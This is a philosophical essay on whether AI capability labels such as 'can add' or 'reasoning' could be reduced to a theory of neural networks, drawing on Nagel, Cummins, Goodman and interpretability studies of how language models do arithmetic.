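# Do AI capability labels form a theory that could be reduced?

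## What reduction requires of the theory that is reduced

A capability label is a word or phrase, such as "reasoning" or "coding", that people use to describe what an AI model can do, based on its behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. A typical benchmark is GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. It has about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, and an answer counts as right if the final number is right. By 2024 the leading language models (neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text) solved more than nine in ten of the test problems, and developers moved on to harder tests. A developer whose model scores this well may say that it "can reason mathematically". That phrase covers much more than the test, because people who use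 it also expect the model to handle problems that nobody has written yet.

Engineers also describe the same model by its architecture, the numerical weights set by training, its training text, and its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. When one thing is described in two ways like this, philosophers of science ask whether one description reduces to the other, roughly as the physics of heat reduces to the mechanics of molecules. On the classical account, reduction relates two bodies of statements, so it requires a theory of networks and their training, as well as statements about capabilities for that theory to explain.

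The theory of neural networks is unfinished. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is emerging, and cites simple empirical laws that researchers already have, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size, training data and computing power. For capabilities, there is a more basic question of whether statements like "this model can reason" belong to a theory, or even to a set of laws.

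In linguistics, the question of whether there is a theory to reduce hardly comes up. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), part of an exchange about language models and the study of language, treats linguistic theory as a high-level account of a messy reality. The paper recommends research into the inner workings of models as a guide to how that account relates to lower-level processes, but expresses some scepticism about how clean the answers will be. Both sides of the exchange start with a higher-level theory, but we can't assume that capability labels form one.

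### Nagel's two conditions

Most discussion of reduction starts from the American philosopher Ernest Nagel. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel defines reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by a theory usually built for another domain. Experimental laws, such as those of the reflection and refraction of light, are generalizations that people have established by observation and can state without a theory that explains them. The explaining theory is the reducing theory, and what it explains is the reduced theory or the reduced laws.

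Some reductions are easy because the two theories share a vocabulary. Galileo described bodies falling near the earth, astronomers described the planets, and Newton's mechanics covered both without needing any new concept for either. Reducing thermodynamics to mechanics is harder because thermodynamics has laws about temperature and entropy, and neither term occurs in the postulates of mechanics. Apart from exceptions that Nagel discusses and sets aside, a valid deduction cannot introduce a descriptive term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises, so a law about temperature cannot be deduced from mechanics alone.

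Nagel drew two formal conditions from this. *Connectability* requires extra assumptions, which philosophers now call bridge principles, that relate whatever "temperature" stands for to traits the reducing theory already describes. *Derivability* requires that all the laws of the reduced science follow logically from the reducing theory and the bridge principles together.

A bridge principle might express a connection of meaning, a convention that scientists adopt, or an empirical hypothesis that two things occur together. It might also hold in both directions ("A if and only if B") or only in one ("if B, then A"). A two-way link lets one replace the higher-level term with its lower-level counterpart in every law where it occurs, but with a one-way link the replacement can fail, and the higher-level laws may not follow from the lower-level theory. Nagel therefore held that connectability is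 not enough by itself for the formal side of a reduction, and that derivability is both necessary and sufficient.

### The gas law

Nagel's worked example is the law of ideal gases, which he called the Boyle-Charles law. Picture a cubic box of side L and volume V, with N molecules in it, each of mass m. The molecules are perfectly elastic, negligibly small compared with the distances between them, and subject to no forces except at impact. A molecule that approaches a wall at speed vₓ bounces back and transfers momentum 2mvₓ. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/vₓ, so its average force on the wall is mvₓ²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure:

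p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V

The angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. Nagel adds a statistical assumption, on which a molecule is equally likely to occupy any small cell of positions and velocities. No direction is then special, and ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the squared speed in all directions together. Since the mean kinetic energy ⟨E⟩ equals ½m⟨v²⟩,

pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

This is as far as mechanics goes, and the equation contains no temperature. The experimental law does: pV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. (Nagel wrote both equations for a given mass of gas, so his k is a different constant.) The bridge principle closes the gap:

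⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT

Putting this into the mechanical equation turns pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩ into pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT, which is NkT.

The bridge principle cannot be just an analysis of what "temperature" means, because people measured and discussed temperature competently long before they knew about molecules. Nagel thought that whether the principle is a convention or a hypothesis depends on how one sets out the theory. If it is the only link between molecules and laboratory measurements, it cannot be tested and works as a convention. If viscosity and heat flow provide other links, a physicist can calculate the molecules' mean energy from those measurements and test the principle by comparing the result with a thermometer reading.

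In *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics* (1982), Kuipers observed that the deduction in this example also works in reverse, since the kinetic equation can be derived from the gas law and the same bridge principle. Most people expect the reduction to go only one way, from the gas to its molecules, and the deduction alone cannot account for that direction.

Nagel's further, non-formal conditions supply some of what is missing. If the kinetic theory had yielded the gas law and nothing else, he wrote, it would have been "dead wood from which only artificially suspended fruit could be gathered." It yielded much more. Allow the molecules some size and some attraction for one another, and the theory leads to van der Waals' law,

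(p + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

where a reflects the attraction and b the size. This fits real gases better than the law the physicists had started with. The theory also tied separate laws together. Avogadro's number, which fixes how many molecules a litre of gas contains under standard conditions, can be calculated from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a fluid and from the structure of crystals, and the values agree.

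Suppose a researcher found a pattern of activity inside networks that was present in all and only the models with high scores on GSM8K. This would be a finding in mechanistic interpretability, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as an effort to link parts of networks and their activations to capacities such as translation or arithmetic. It might well explain how those models get their answers. In Nagel's terms, though, the researcher would have only a candidate bridge principle, and a reduction would also need a law about reasoning that could be derived with its help.

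### Experimental laws without a theory

Nagel's central definition of reduction requires deriving the experimental laws of the reduced science and, "if it has an adequate theory, its theory as well". The reduced science therefore need not have an adequate theory. A few pages earlier, Nagel had remarked that a science will in general have its own experimental laws whether or not it has a comprehensive theory.

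Later accounts often leave out the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* quotes the sentence in full, then restates its basic idea as one theory being derivable from another. The textbook version of Nagel mostly takes this form. Van Riel, in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model* (2011), argued that the official model and its usual presentation do not fit the careful remarks Nagel made while developing it.

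William Wimsatt, David Hull, Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull, and Sahotra Sarkar all criticized Nagel's model as too narrow because it covers only the reduction of theories. Their complaint is that biology and neuroscience should be possible candidates for reduction, even though they work largely with partial models, idealizations and diagrams rather than the full-fledged theories of physics. This seems right about the textbook version of Nagel's model but only half right about the definition he actually wrote, since a science with good experimental laws and no overarching theory can still meet that definition. The complaint still applies to any field that has neither such laws nor such a theory.

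So it is not enough, if one wants to show that capability talk is no candidate for reduction, to point out that it lacks a theory. Everyone can agree that no Newton of capabilities has appeared. One would have to show that it has no experimental laws either. A defender of capability talk, for their part, needs more than a pile of scores. Nagel sorted the statements of a science into classes, and reports of particular observations, such as that there was a total eclipse in northern Brazil on 29 May 1919, form a class separate from laws. "This model solved 95 per cent of the problems on Tuesday" is a statement of that kind. Nor does it help to borrow laws from elsewhere. An astronomer relies on the optics of the telescope without counting optics as part of mechanics, and in the same way a researcher who uses sampling statistics to put an error bar on a benchmark score has not thereby found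 a law about capabilities. (Nagel wrote about physics, chemistry and biology. Sorting benchmark results into his classes is an extension of his scheme.)

He also required that the terms in the laws have settled meanings, though he conceded that few sciences in active development live up to this fully. One of his illustrations fits capability labels closely. Imagine someone who understands "temperature" only as the reading of a mercury thermometer. Told that a substance melts at fifteen thousand degrees, this person might reply that the statement is meaningless, since mercury turns to vapour a little above 350 °C. The puzzle disappears once they learn that electrical resistance and thermocouple currents also vary with temperature, and learn the laws that connect these instruments. "Temperature" can outrun any one thermometer because of those laws. If "mathematical reasoning" means a score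 on GSM8K, the label has a fairly exact sense and no application outside the test. If it means something more general, somebody has to say what connects one test of it to another. (Some psychologists have held that a whole network of laws can give such a term its meaning.)

Whatever a model can do depends on its weights and the way it is run, but this leaves open whether any general statement about reasoning follows from any general statement about networks. Nagel thought that treating reduction as a question about the "natures" of things, without reference to laws, generated spurious problems. Those natures are not open to inspection; scientists have to state them in a theory and then work out what the theory implies. A printout of several hundred billion weights is not a theory in this sense, so it does not by itself settle whether capabilities are nothing over and above the network.

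Nagel also denied that reduction makes what it explains unreal. If physiologists one day state the exact conditions under which headaches occur, headaches will not turn out to be illusory. The same would presumably be true of reasoning in a language model, where a derivation would give someone a reason to trust the label.

### Correction, replacement and multiple realization

Even the simple case of reducing Galileo's law of falling bodies to Newton's theory fails the standard of strict deduction. Under Galileo's law, a falling body's acceleration is constant, but Newton's theory implies that it increases slightly as the body nears the centre of the earth. Because the two are inconsistent, Newton's theory can yield only an approximation to Galileo's law. Nagel accepted this in 1970 and allowed approximations among the auxiliary assumptions.

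In Kenneth Schaffner's model of reduction, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*. The corrected version has to predict better than the original in almost all cases, show where the original went wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and remain closely analogous to it. Schaffner's favourite example came from optics, where Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations to modify Fresnel's formulas for reflected and refracted light and derived formulas close but not identical to the originals. Schaffner also allowed for partial reductions, which cover most of a domain but leave exceptions, and he thought that even the most sweeping reductions in physics break down somewhere.

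The New Wave reductionists Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle went further. They proposed to construct an image of the old theory entirely in the vocabulary of the reducing theory, and then to judge how closely the image matches the original. The match can range from nearly perfect to very poor. In the first case scientists keep the old concepts and can identify them with lower-level ones. In the second they drop the old concepts, as chemists dropped phlogiston once they had the oxygen theory of combustion. Critics doubted that this was a new model. Ronald Endicott objected that the account of near-perfect matches restates Nagel, while very poor matches lead to replacement, not reduction. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann 2010) defended a Nagelian account as the right one all along.

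The scale is attractive for capability labels because a future theory of networks might keep "arithmetic" and discard "reasoning". But Schaffner's account and the New Wave's both still require something to reduce. Chemists could compare phlogiston theory with oxygen theory because phlogiston theory included generalizations about combustion. Without generalizations, there is nothing for Schaffner's corrected version to correct or for the New Wave's image to resemble.

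A weaker model of reduction by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim leads to the same conclusion. They dropped the logical link between the two theories and required, in essence, that the reducing theory explain every observation the reduced theory explains, with greater systematic power. If capability labels only summarize observations and explain none, any theory automatically meets the requirement to explain what they explain, and we would learn nothing about capabilities from such a reduction.

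The best-known argument against reduction also depends on higher-level laws. In "Special Sciences" (1974), Jerry Fodor used the example of Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which people can make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. These events have almost nothing physical in common, so Fodor concluded that no single physical kind corresponds to "monetary exchange", and hence that no suitable bridge principle exists. When different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property, philosophers call it multiple realization.

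Suppose the law to be derived is that everything with F has G, where F and G are higher-level properties. Things of type P₁ have F, and so do things of a quite different type P₂. The lower-level theory may imply that everything of type P₁ has a feature Q₁ that is sufficient for G. Deriving the law this way also requires the premise that everything with F is of type P₁, which is false because things of type P₂ have F too. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom state in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* that one-way links from P₁ to F and from P₂ to F are enough to explain each individual case of F but not to deduce the laws about F.

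One reply is to replace F with a long disjunction, "P₁ or P₂ or …", and defend the disjunction as a legitimate kind. Another, from David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim, is to reduce locally, so that pain in humans has one reducing theory and pain in octopuses another. Esfeld and his co-authors object that local reduction breaks up the concept whose success needed explaining.

The multiple realization argument against reduction starts with a law, "everything with F has G", and concerns whether anyone can derive it. Fodor used Gresham's law, and Esfeld and colleagues stipulate that the theory they discuss contains "laws or law-like generalizations". Someone applying the argument to AI could point out that two networks with different architectures and entirely different weights can both solve word problems. But if F is "reasoning", it is not clear what G would be. Until someone specifies G, multiple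 realization gives no reason to call capabilities irreducible.

Kim argued that if the realizers of a property differ enough in their causes and effects to count as several kinds, the property is too mixed to figure in laws. If he is right, great variety among the networks given the same label would be evidence that there are no laws about that label. Fodor would have denied this, since he held that economics has laws even though its properties are realized in very different ways. Either way, one has to examine the generalizations about a label to find out whether they are laws.

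### What makes a generalization lawlike

Many true generalizations are not laws. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) illustrates the difference with two examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us reason to believe that the next piece will. But finding that one man in a certain room is a third son gives us no reason to believe that the next man is, even if everyone in the room happens to be one. The copper generalization also supports the counterfactual that this wooden spoon would have conducted electricity if it had been copper. The generalization about the room does not support the claim that a man outside would have been a third son if he had walked in.

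The distinction between accidental and lawlike generalizations also applies to claims about AI models. "Every model that the company released last year scored under 60 per cent" may be true, but we can't infer anything from it about a model that the company trained and decided not to release, whereas we could from a lawlike generalization.

Goodman showed that the trouble can also lie in the choice of words. A thing is "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for the rest. Goodman called predicates that we may rightly extend to new cases *projectible*. His account of which predicates are projectible relied on entrenchment,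 meaning their history of use in earlier projections.

Benchmarks raise a less artificial version of the puzzle. A model could be described as one that "solves word problems" or as one that "solves word problems that were on the web before its training ended, and fails on the others". If every problem in the test was online in time to enter the training data, a perfect score supports both descriptions equally. Newly written problems would distinguish them. Entrenchment may help less here than it seems to, because a word like "reasoning" became entrenched through predictions about people. A person who solves one page of word problems can usually solve the next, but whether a network can do the same is part of what we want to find out.

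In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposed a test that fits experimental science better than the search for universal laws. A generalization passes if it is *invariant*, which means that it continues to hold under at least some interventions. An intervention on one quantity with respect to another is a change to the first that affects the second, if at all, only through the first. Heating a gas in a rigid container, for example, raises the pressure as pV = NkT implies. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger will not cause one. Both relations can be used for prediction, but only the gas law can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities.

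Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalization can have exceptions and still pass. Any science outside fundamental physics needs this allowance. Economists hold that a higher price lowers demand *other things being equal*, and Fodor accepted laws of that sort in the special sciences. A familiar worry is that the qualification empties the law of content, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a case where other things weren't equal. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) proposed that whatever excuses an exception must also explain something else. The gas law pV = NkT meets this standard. It becomes inaccurate as a gas approaches the point where it liquefies, and the attraction between molecules that causes the inaccuracy also explains why the gas liquefies.

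A developer might say that a model can reason but that an oddly worded prompt confused it. This excuse may be fair, depending on whether the developer could have predicted which wordings would cause the model to fail, and whether the same account explains anything besides the failure.

### Four questions for each candidate

Nagel's conditions and these tests for lawlikeness lead to four questions that one can put to any generalization about what AI models can do.

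1. Do capability labels occur in the generalization? A quick check is to cross out the label and write in "score on such-and-such a benchmark". If nothing changes, the generalization is about the benchmark. It may still be an excellent law, and even one that somebody can derive, but its derivation would not reduce any talk of reasoning or coding.

2. Does it hold for untested models and under intervention? A curve drawn through last year's models has to fit models that had no part in drawing it. It should also hold when someone deliberately changes the architecture, the training data or the skill in question, at least over some range that its proponents can name.

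3. Can anyone state its exceptions in advance? Exceptions as such do no harm. What counts against a generalization is a list of excuses that grows with each failure and explains nothing else.

4. Has anyone derived it from a lower-level theory, or could anyone? After Schaffner it would be unreasonable to insist on an exact derivation, and a corrected version of the generalization will do. The answer also needs a date. Nagel pointed out that thermodynamics, which physicists did eventually derive from a mechanics with statistical assumptions about molecules, was not reducible to the mechanics of 1700.

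## A single label, "this model can add"

The smallest capability claim applies one label to one model. "This model can add" is a good test case because everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer, which is hardly true of "this model can reason". If even this claim offers nothing that could be reduced, the reason can't be that the label is vague.

### What it takes to be able to add

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose an account of what sentences like "this model can add" mean. Roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities along these lines since the early twentieth century. Most of the paper is about what each part of this definition could mean for a language model.

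To test whether a model can add, an evaluator needs *queries*, which are addition problems, and a *success condition*, which is a rule for deciding whether the model has added. For positive two-digit integers, a query is one of 8,100 pairs, such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum, 57. The evaluator has to turn each pair into text before a language model can process it, for instance with the template "What is x + y?", and the model may give a different answer if the template changes.

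The choice of template is one of the *background conditions*. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its architecture and weights define. This function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. Everything outside this function is background, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking an output from the scores, and the prompt. They regard this boundary as largely a convention and chose it because evaluators vary the background conditions from test to test while the function stays the same.

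One simple proposal is that a model can add if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably gives the right sum. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most machine-learning researchers have something like this in mind. Requiring reliability rules out a program that prints random tokens and occasionally gets a sum right. It makes sense to require only *some* set of conditions, since a model can do badly for reasons that have little to do with its ability, as a person can in poor light. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the bare prompt "a+b=" produced significantly worse results than a prompt with further instructions. With the better prompts, Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. Whether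 GPT-J and Pythia "can add" depends on how much reliability we require, and Harding and Sharadin let that threshold vary with the capability.

The simple proposal fails because a model can be right for the wrong reason. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model prints the correct sum without adding anything. Memorised test items cause the same problem in practice. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so its good results on that collection were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

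So they put a condition inside the definition. A model can add if, under some set of background conditions, its output is reliably the right sum across queries whenever that output is best explained by its being directed at adding. The "directed at" clause stands in for trying, and it does not require the model to have a will or intentions. They offer a behavioural test: an output is directed at adding if it changes when the numbers change, say from 23 to 24, and stays the same when only the wording changes, say to "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model with orders to print 57 fails this test because it still prints 57 when 23 becomes 24. A wrong answer can pass the test, in which case the model tried to add and failed.

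In the evaluation procedure that follows from this, the evaluator discards every output that was not directed at adding and counts the successes among the rest. To discard a wrong answer, the evaluator has to say what the output was directed at instead, and that explanation can be tested, so not just any wrong answer can be excused by saying the model wasn't trying. For example, if the model was repeating a number on request, then putting 58 in the request should produce 58. This comes close to Pietroski and Rey's demand that whatever excuses an exception should also explain something else. Harding and Sharadin do not discuss that demand, but they do warn that the remaining evidence is weak if the model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

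The definition also covers sums that nobody has given the model, so the label "this model can add" supports claims about untested cases.

This conditional definition of ability has problems. No behavioural test can separate two activities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, and Harding and Sharadin think evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model. Conditional definitions also face an older difficulty, though it matters little for addition. If safety training worked so perfectly that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say the training had removed the ability. One repair requires that the model also have some practically available action by which it would succeed.

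### Laws that do not explain

Saying that the model answered 57 "because it can add" explains little. The philosopher of psychology Robert Cummins made a more general version of this objection in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*. He was responding to the view, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws and explain a law by deducing it from deeper laws. Cummins argued that a law describes what happens but not how or why.

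Molière made fun of doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. Cummins thought that citing a law to explain something always amounts to this. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a speaker's mouth tend to hear the consonant the mouth appears to be making, even if the sound they receive is different. Psychologists have confirmed the effect well, but nobody would cite it to explain what a particular listener heard, because that is just an instance of the effect.

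Cummins called regularities like this *effects*. An effect holds of a special kind of system because of how that system is put together, and scientists have to explain it. Physicists use the word in the same way. Einstein, for example, won his Nobel Prize for explaining the photoelectric effect. Cummins saw no prospect of a psychological counterpart to Newton's *Principia*, built on a few axioms. He remarked that nobody would want an axiomatic treatment of the effects exhibited by the liver or the internal combustion engine. We want to know how the liver's constitution and organization produce its effects.

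His example from physics is Balmer's formula. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, and in 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for them:

λ = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

Setting n = 3 gives a red line at about 656 nanometres, and n = 4 gives a blue-green one at about 486. Lines in the predicted places confirm the formula, but no one thinks the formula explains why they are there. Hempel's side conceded this and looked for a criterion to separate such cases from laws that do explain. Cummins suspected that they never found one because no such difference exists.

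He also argued that people mistake prediction for explanation. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and Newton's explanation of the tides did not improve the tables. Physicists understand well how a leaf falls but cannot predict its path. So even if the label "this model can add" predicts a model's answers perfectly, it may explain nothing about them.

The claim that no laws explain is probably too strong. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver discuss laws that describe a regularity but not the mechanism behind it, and they distinguish two kinds of explanation we might want from such a law. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the balloon's volume to the temperature she raised. This is an *etiological* explanation, one that cites earlier causes. But the gas law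 doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates in symbols that they do. For that we need a *constitutive* explanation, which describes the parts of the gas and what they do.

The same distinction shows that a capability label has a limited use. Suppose a shop's totals came out right this month because the owner had switched to a model that can add. The label then identifies a difference that mattered and rules out luck as the explanation. But it doesn't explain how the model gets from 23 and 34 to 57. Used that way, it is a dormitive virtue, since it only restates that the model can add.

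### Two machines that multiply

Cummins held that psychology's main task is to explain *capacities*, such as the capacity to see depth, to plan or to learn a language, and that effects are a secondary concern. He treated a capacity as a complicated disposition and modelled it on solubility. Salt is soluble if, other things being equal, it would dissolve when put in water. Harding and Sharadin's definition has much the same form. Cummins added that anything with a disposition satisfies a law, though only a "law in situ", which holds of a certain kind of thing because of its constitution. On his view, then, "this model can add" does express a modest law.

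He explained the difference between capacities and effects with two imaginary machines. M1 multiplies by the school method of partial products. M2 multiplies by repeated addition, so that 12 × N means adding N twelve times. Both machines have the capacity to multiply. But M2 takes twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N, because it performs twice as many additions, whereas M1 takes roughly the same time over both. M1's time goes up in steps, as the multiplier gains digits. Cummins called M2's pattern the "linearity effect". It is a by-product of how M2 multiplies, and multiplying does not require it. (In one sentence Cummins attributes the effect to M1, which must be a slip, since he has just said that M1 does not show it.)

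Effects of this kind are of little interest in themselves, but they are useful evidence when two theories give the same account of what a system can do and different accounts of how it does it. They can also be misleading, as Cummins showed by imagining a third machine, M3, that works out how long a machine using repeated addition would take and times its answers to match.

### Balmer's formula and Bohr's atom

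Even if labels explain nothing, a lower-level theory might still reduce them. In a reduction, the reduced law is the thing explained, so a law that explains nothing can still be a candidate. Balmer's formula is such a law, and Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom in 1913.

In Bohr's model the electron of a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with energies

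Eₙ = −hcR/n²

Here h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light, and R is a constant that Bohr could calculate from h and the charge and mass of the electron. When the electron drops from orbit n to orbit 2, the atom gives off the difference as light, whose wavelength λ satisfies hc/λ = Eₙ − E₂. Putting in the energies and dividing by hc gives

1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²) = R(n² − 4)/(4n²)

and turning this upside down gives

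λ = (4/R) × n²/(n² − 4)

This is Balmer's formula, with 4/R where Balmer had a number fitted to the data. Using the measurements of the electron available in 1913, Bohr calculated a constant within about six per cent of the one spectroscopists had found.

The case fits Nagel's scheme well, although Bohr himself didn't argue in those terms. Balmer's formula gives wavelengths and Bohr's model gives the energies of orbits, so the equation hc/λ = Eₙ − E₂, which connects the two, works as a bridge principle. Replacing orbit 2 with orbit 1 or orbit 3 gives other series of hydrogen lines, in the ultraviolet and the infrared, that Balmer's formula doesn't cover. Balmer's formula also follows from quantum mechanics, which replaced Bohr's model in the 1920s.

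Nagel's definition requires only an experimental law, and Balmer's formula is one. The gas law is another, and physicists reduced it even though it does not explain why gases expand when heated.

If anything, Cummins's argument makes reduction look more appropriate, since effects are regularities that need a lower-level explanation. He would presumably have credited Bohr's success to what the model implies about the atom's structure, rather than to the deduction itself.

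### What the label lacks

To reduce a label in Nagel's way, we need a law that contains it, of the form "everything with F has G". Let F be "can add". The obvious candidate for G is "gives the right sum when it tries", which is what "can add" means on Harding and Sharadin's analysis. So "every model that can add gives the right sum when it tries" is true by definition, like "every bachelor is unmarried". Neither experiments nor a theory of neural networks is relevant to it, whereas physicists had to establish the gas law by experiment.

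One might object that the conditional is empirical when we apply it to a particular model. That Llama3.1-8B correctly answers nearly all of 10,000 sums is a contingent fact about that network, and a full description of its weights and how it runs should imply it. I think the objection is sound as far as it goes, and this is the closest a single label comes to being reducible.

This kind of derivation, though, would establish a fact about only one network, whereas Balmer's formula applies to hydrogen wherever it occurs. We would learn nothing from a derivation for Llama about the next network with the same label. The derivation wouldn't need the label either, since the result could be stated as a relation between inputs and outputs without mentioning the capability. A bare label contains no generalization beyond its own conditional.

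There could be such generalizations. Perhaps every language model that can add two-digit numbers can also subtract them, or makes more mistakes when the numbers get longer. But Cummins's multipliers suggest why such laws may be hard to find. The linearity effect is a decent law that supports counterfactuals and follows from M2's program, but it is about repeated addition, and M1 can multiply without obeying it.

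Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and studied the cases where a digit came out one too high or one too low. To get a column right, the model needs the carry from the columns to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry into the hundreds column is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the network's internal state tracks the continuous quantity, here 1.51, with some random noise, and that an error occurs when the noise pushes it past a whole number. If so, errors should be more likely at 0.98 or 1.02 than at 1.51. The errors did cluster near whole numbers, in the pattern the proposal predicts.

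This pattern is a respectable generalization, and it has an explanation. It is also what Cummins calls an effect. A pocket calculator can add without showing this pattern, and a network that handled carries differently might not show it either. So deriving the pattern from the theory of networks would reduce only a law about one way of adding.

### How one language model adds

A capacity can be explained without any laws about it. Cummins described one method, *functional analysis*, which breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities and specifies how they fit together, as a flow chart does. An assembly line can build a car because each station can do some simple job and the jobs follow in the right order. The simpler capacities need not belong to separate parts. A cook's ability to bake a cake, for example, breaks down into other abilities of the whole cook. But the analysis must eventually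 reach capacities that we can explain by how the system is built. Otherwise, we have no reason to think that we have described how this particular system performs the task.

Kantamneni and Tegmark did much of this analysis for GPT-J, a model from 2021. They found that its internal representation of a number a fits a shape they call a generalized helix. One component grows in proportion to a, and the others give its position on four dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. (The position on a dial of period T is the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T).) On the ten-step dial, 23 is at 3 and 34 is at 4, and adding the two turns gives 7, the last digit of 57. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, bring the helices for a and b to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of the network's 28. The feed-forward blocks, which process each position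 separately, build the helix for a + b in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into scores for the possible answers in layers 19 to 27. To test whether GPT-J uses these helices, the researchers ran it on one sum, replaced part of its internal state with the values their fitted helix gives for another sum, and measured how far the output moved towards the other sum's answer. Using the helix with all four dials had nearly as much effect as copying in the actual internal state from the other sum.

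Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network combines the two helices using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step, so the account is incomplete. They also caution that other models may add differently, and that the helix for a + b has less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues explain the same ability differently. They argue that arithmetic in language models comes from a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for these neurons in three Llama-3 models and found a compact set that the models use for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem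 in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction.

If Naganna and colleagues interpret that result correctly, it is good evidence for Harding and Sharadin's idea that the wrong background conditions can hide an ability without removing it. I am a little cautious because the same study found that a simple probe can already read the answer from the network's state in those layers, so the transplant may partly just carry the finished answer across.

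The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 7 could be a heuristic on one and a reader of the ten-step dial on the other. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. A bag of heuristics might even count as the ability to add. Harding and Sharadin allow that someone whose shortcut always gives the right answer has the ability in question.

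The researchers start from the fact that a network adds and explain it by the network's parts and how they are organized, which is a constitutive explanation in Siegel and Craver's sense. Whichever of the competing explanations is correct, it does not involve deriving a theory of addition.

### Whether this counts as reduction

Even philosophers who agree about mechanisms differ on whether to call such explanations reductions. Carl Craver argued against calling them that in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). To explain how a mouse learns its way around a maze, researchers study the animal's behaviour, the spatial map in its hippocampus, the strengthening of synapses and the receptors that make the strengthening possible. Findings from each field limit what researchers in the others can propose, and researchers work from lower levels to higher ones as well as the reverse. Craver saw this as researchers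 in different fields building one explanation together, without deriving a theory at one level from a theory at another.

William Bechtel, in *Mental Mechanisms* (2008), was more willing to call it reduction when scientists explain what a system does by its parts and their operations. He denied that this makes higher-level science dispensable, because what the parts do depends on their organization and the system's surroundings, which can't be learned by studying the parts alone. Schaffner, whose model of reduction allowed for corrected laws, was also more favorable to reduction. By 2006 he was distinguishing the rare "sweeping" reductions of physics from "creeping" ones, the partial, piecemeal causal explanations that make up most progress in biology.

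This disagreement is partly about what "reduction" means. The meaning matters for claims about AI, because saying that researchers have reduced a model's ability to add could mean that they have found a mechanism or that they have derived a law. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work supports only the claim about a mechanism. In Bechtel's sense of reduction, a single label is enough to start from, provided it picks out something definite that the system does.

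That proviso is easy to meet for addition but may be hard to meet elsewhere. Cummins pointed out that no function from board positions to moves amounts to playing intelligent chess, because good players choose different moves in the same position. He thought the only practical way to specify such a function is to write a program that computes it. But then the description of the capacity already contains one explanation of it, and it is hard to say what two rival explanations would both be explaining. "Reasoning" looks more like chess than like addition in this respect.

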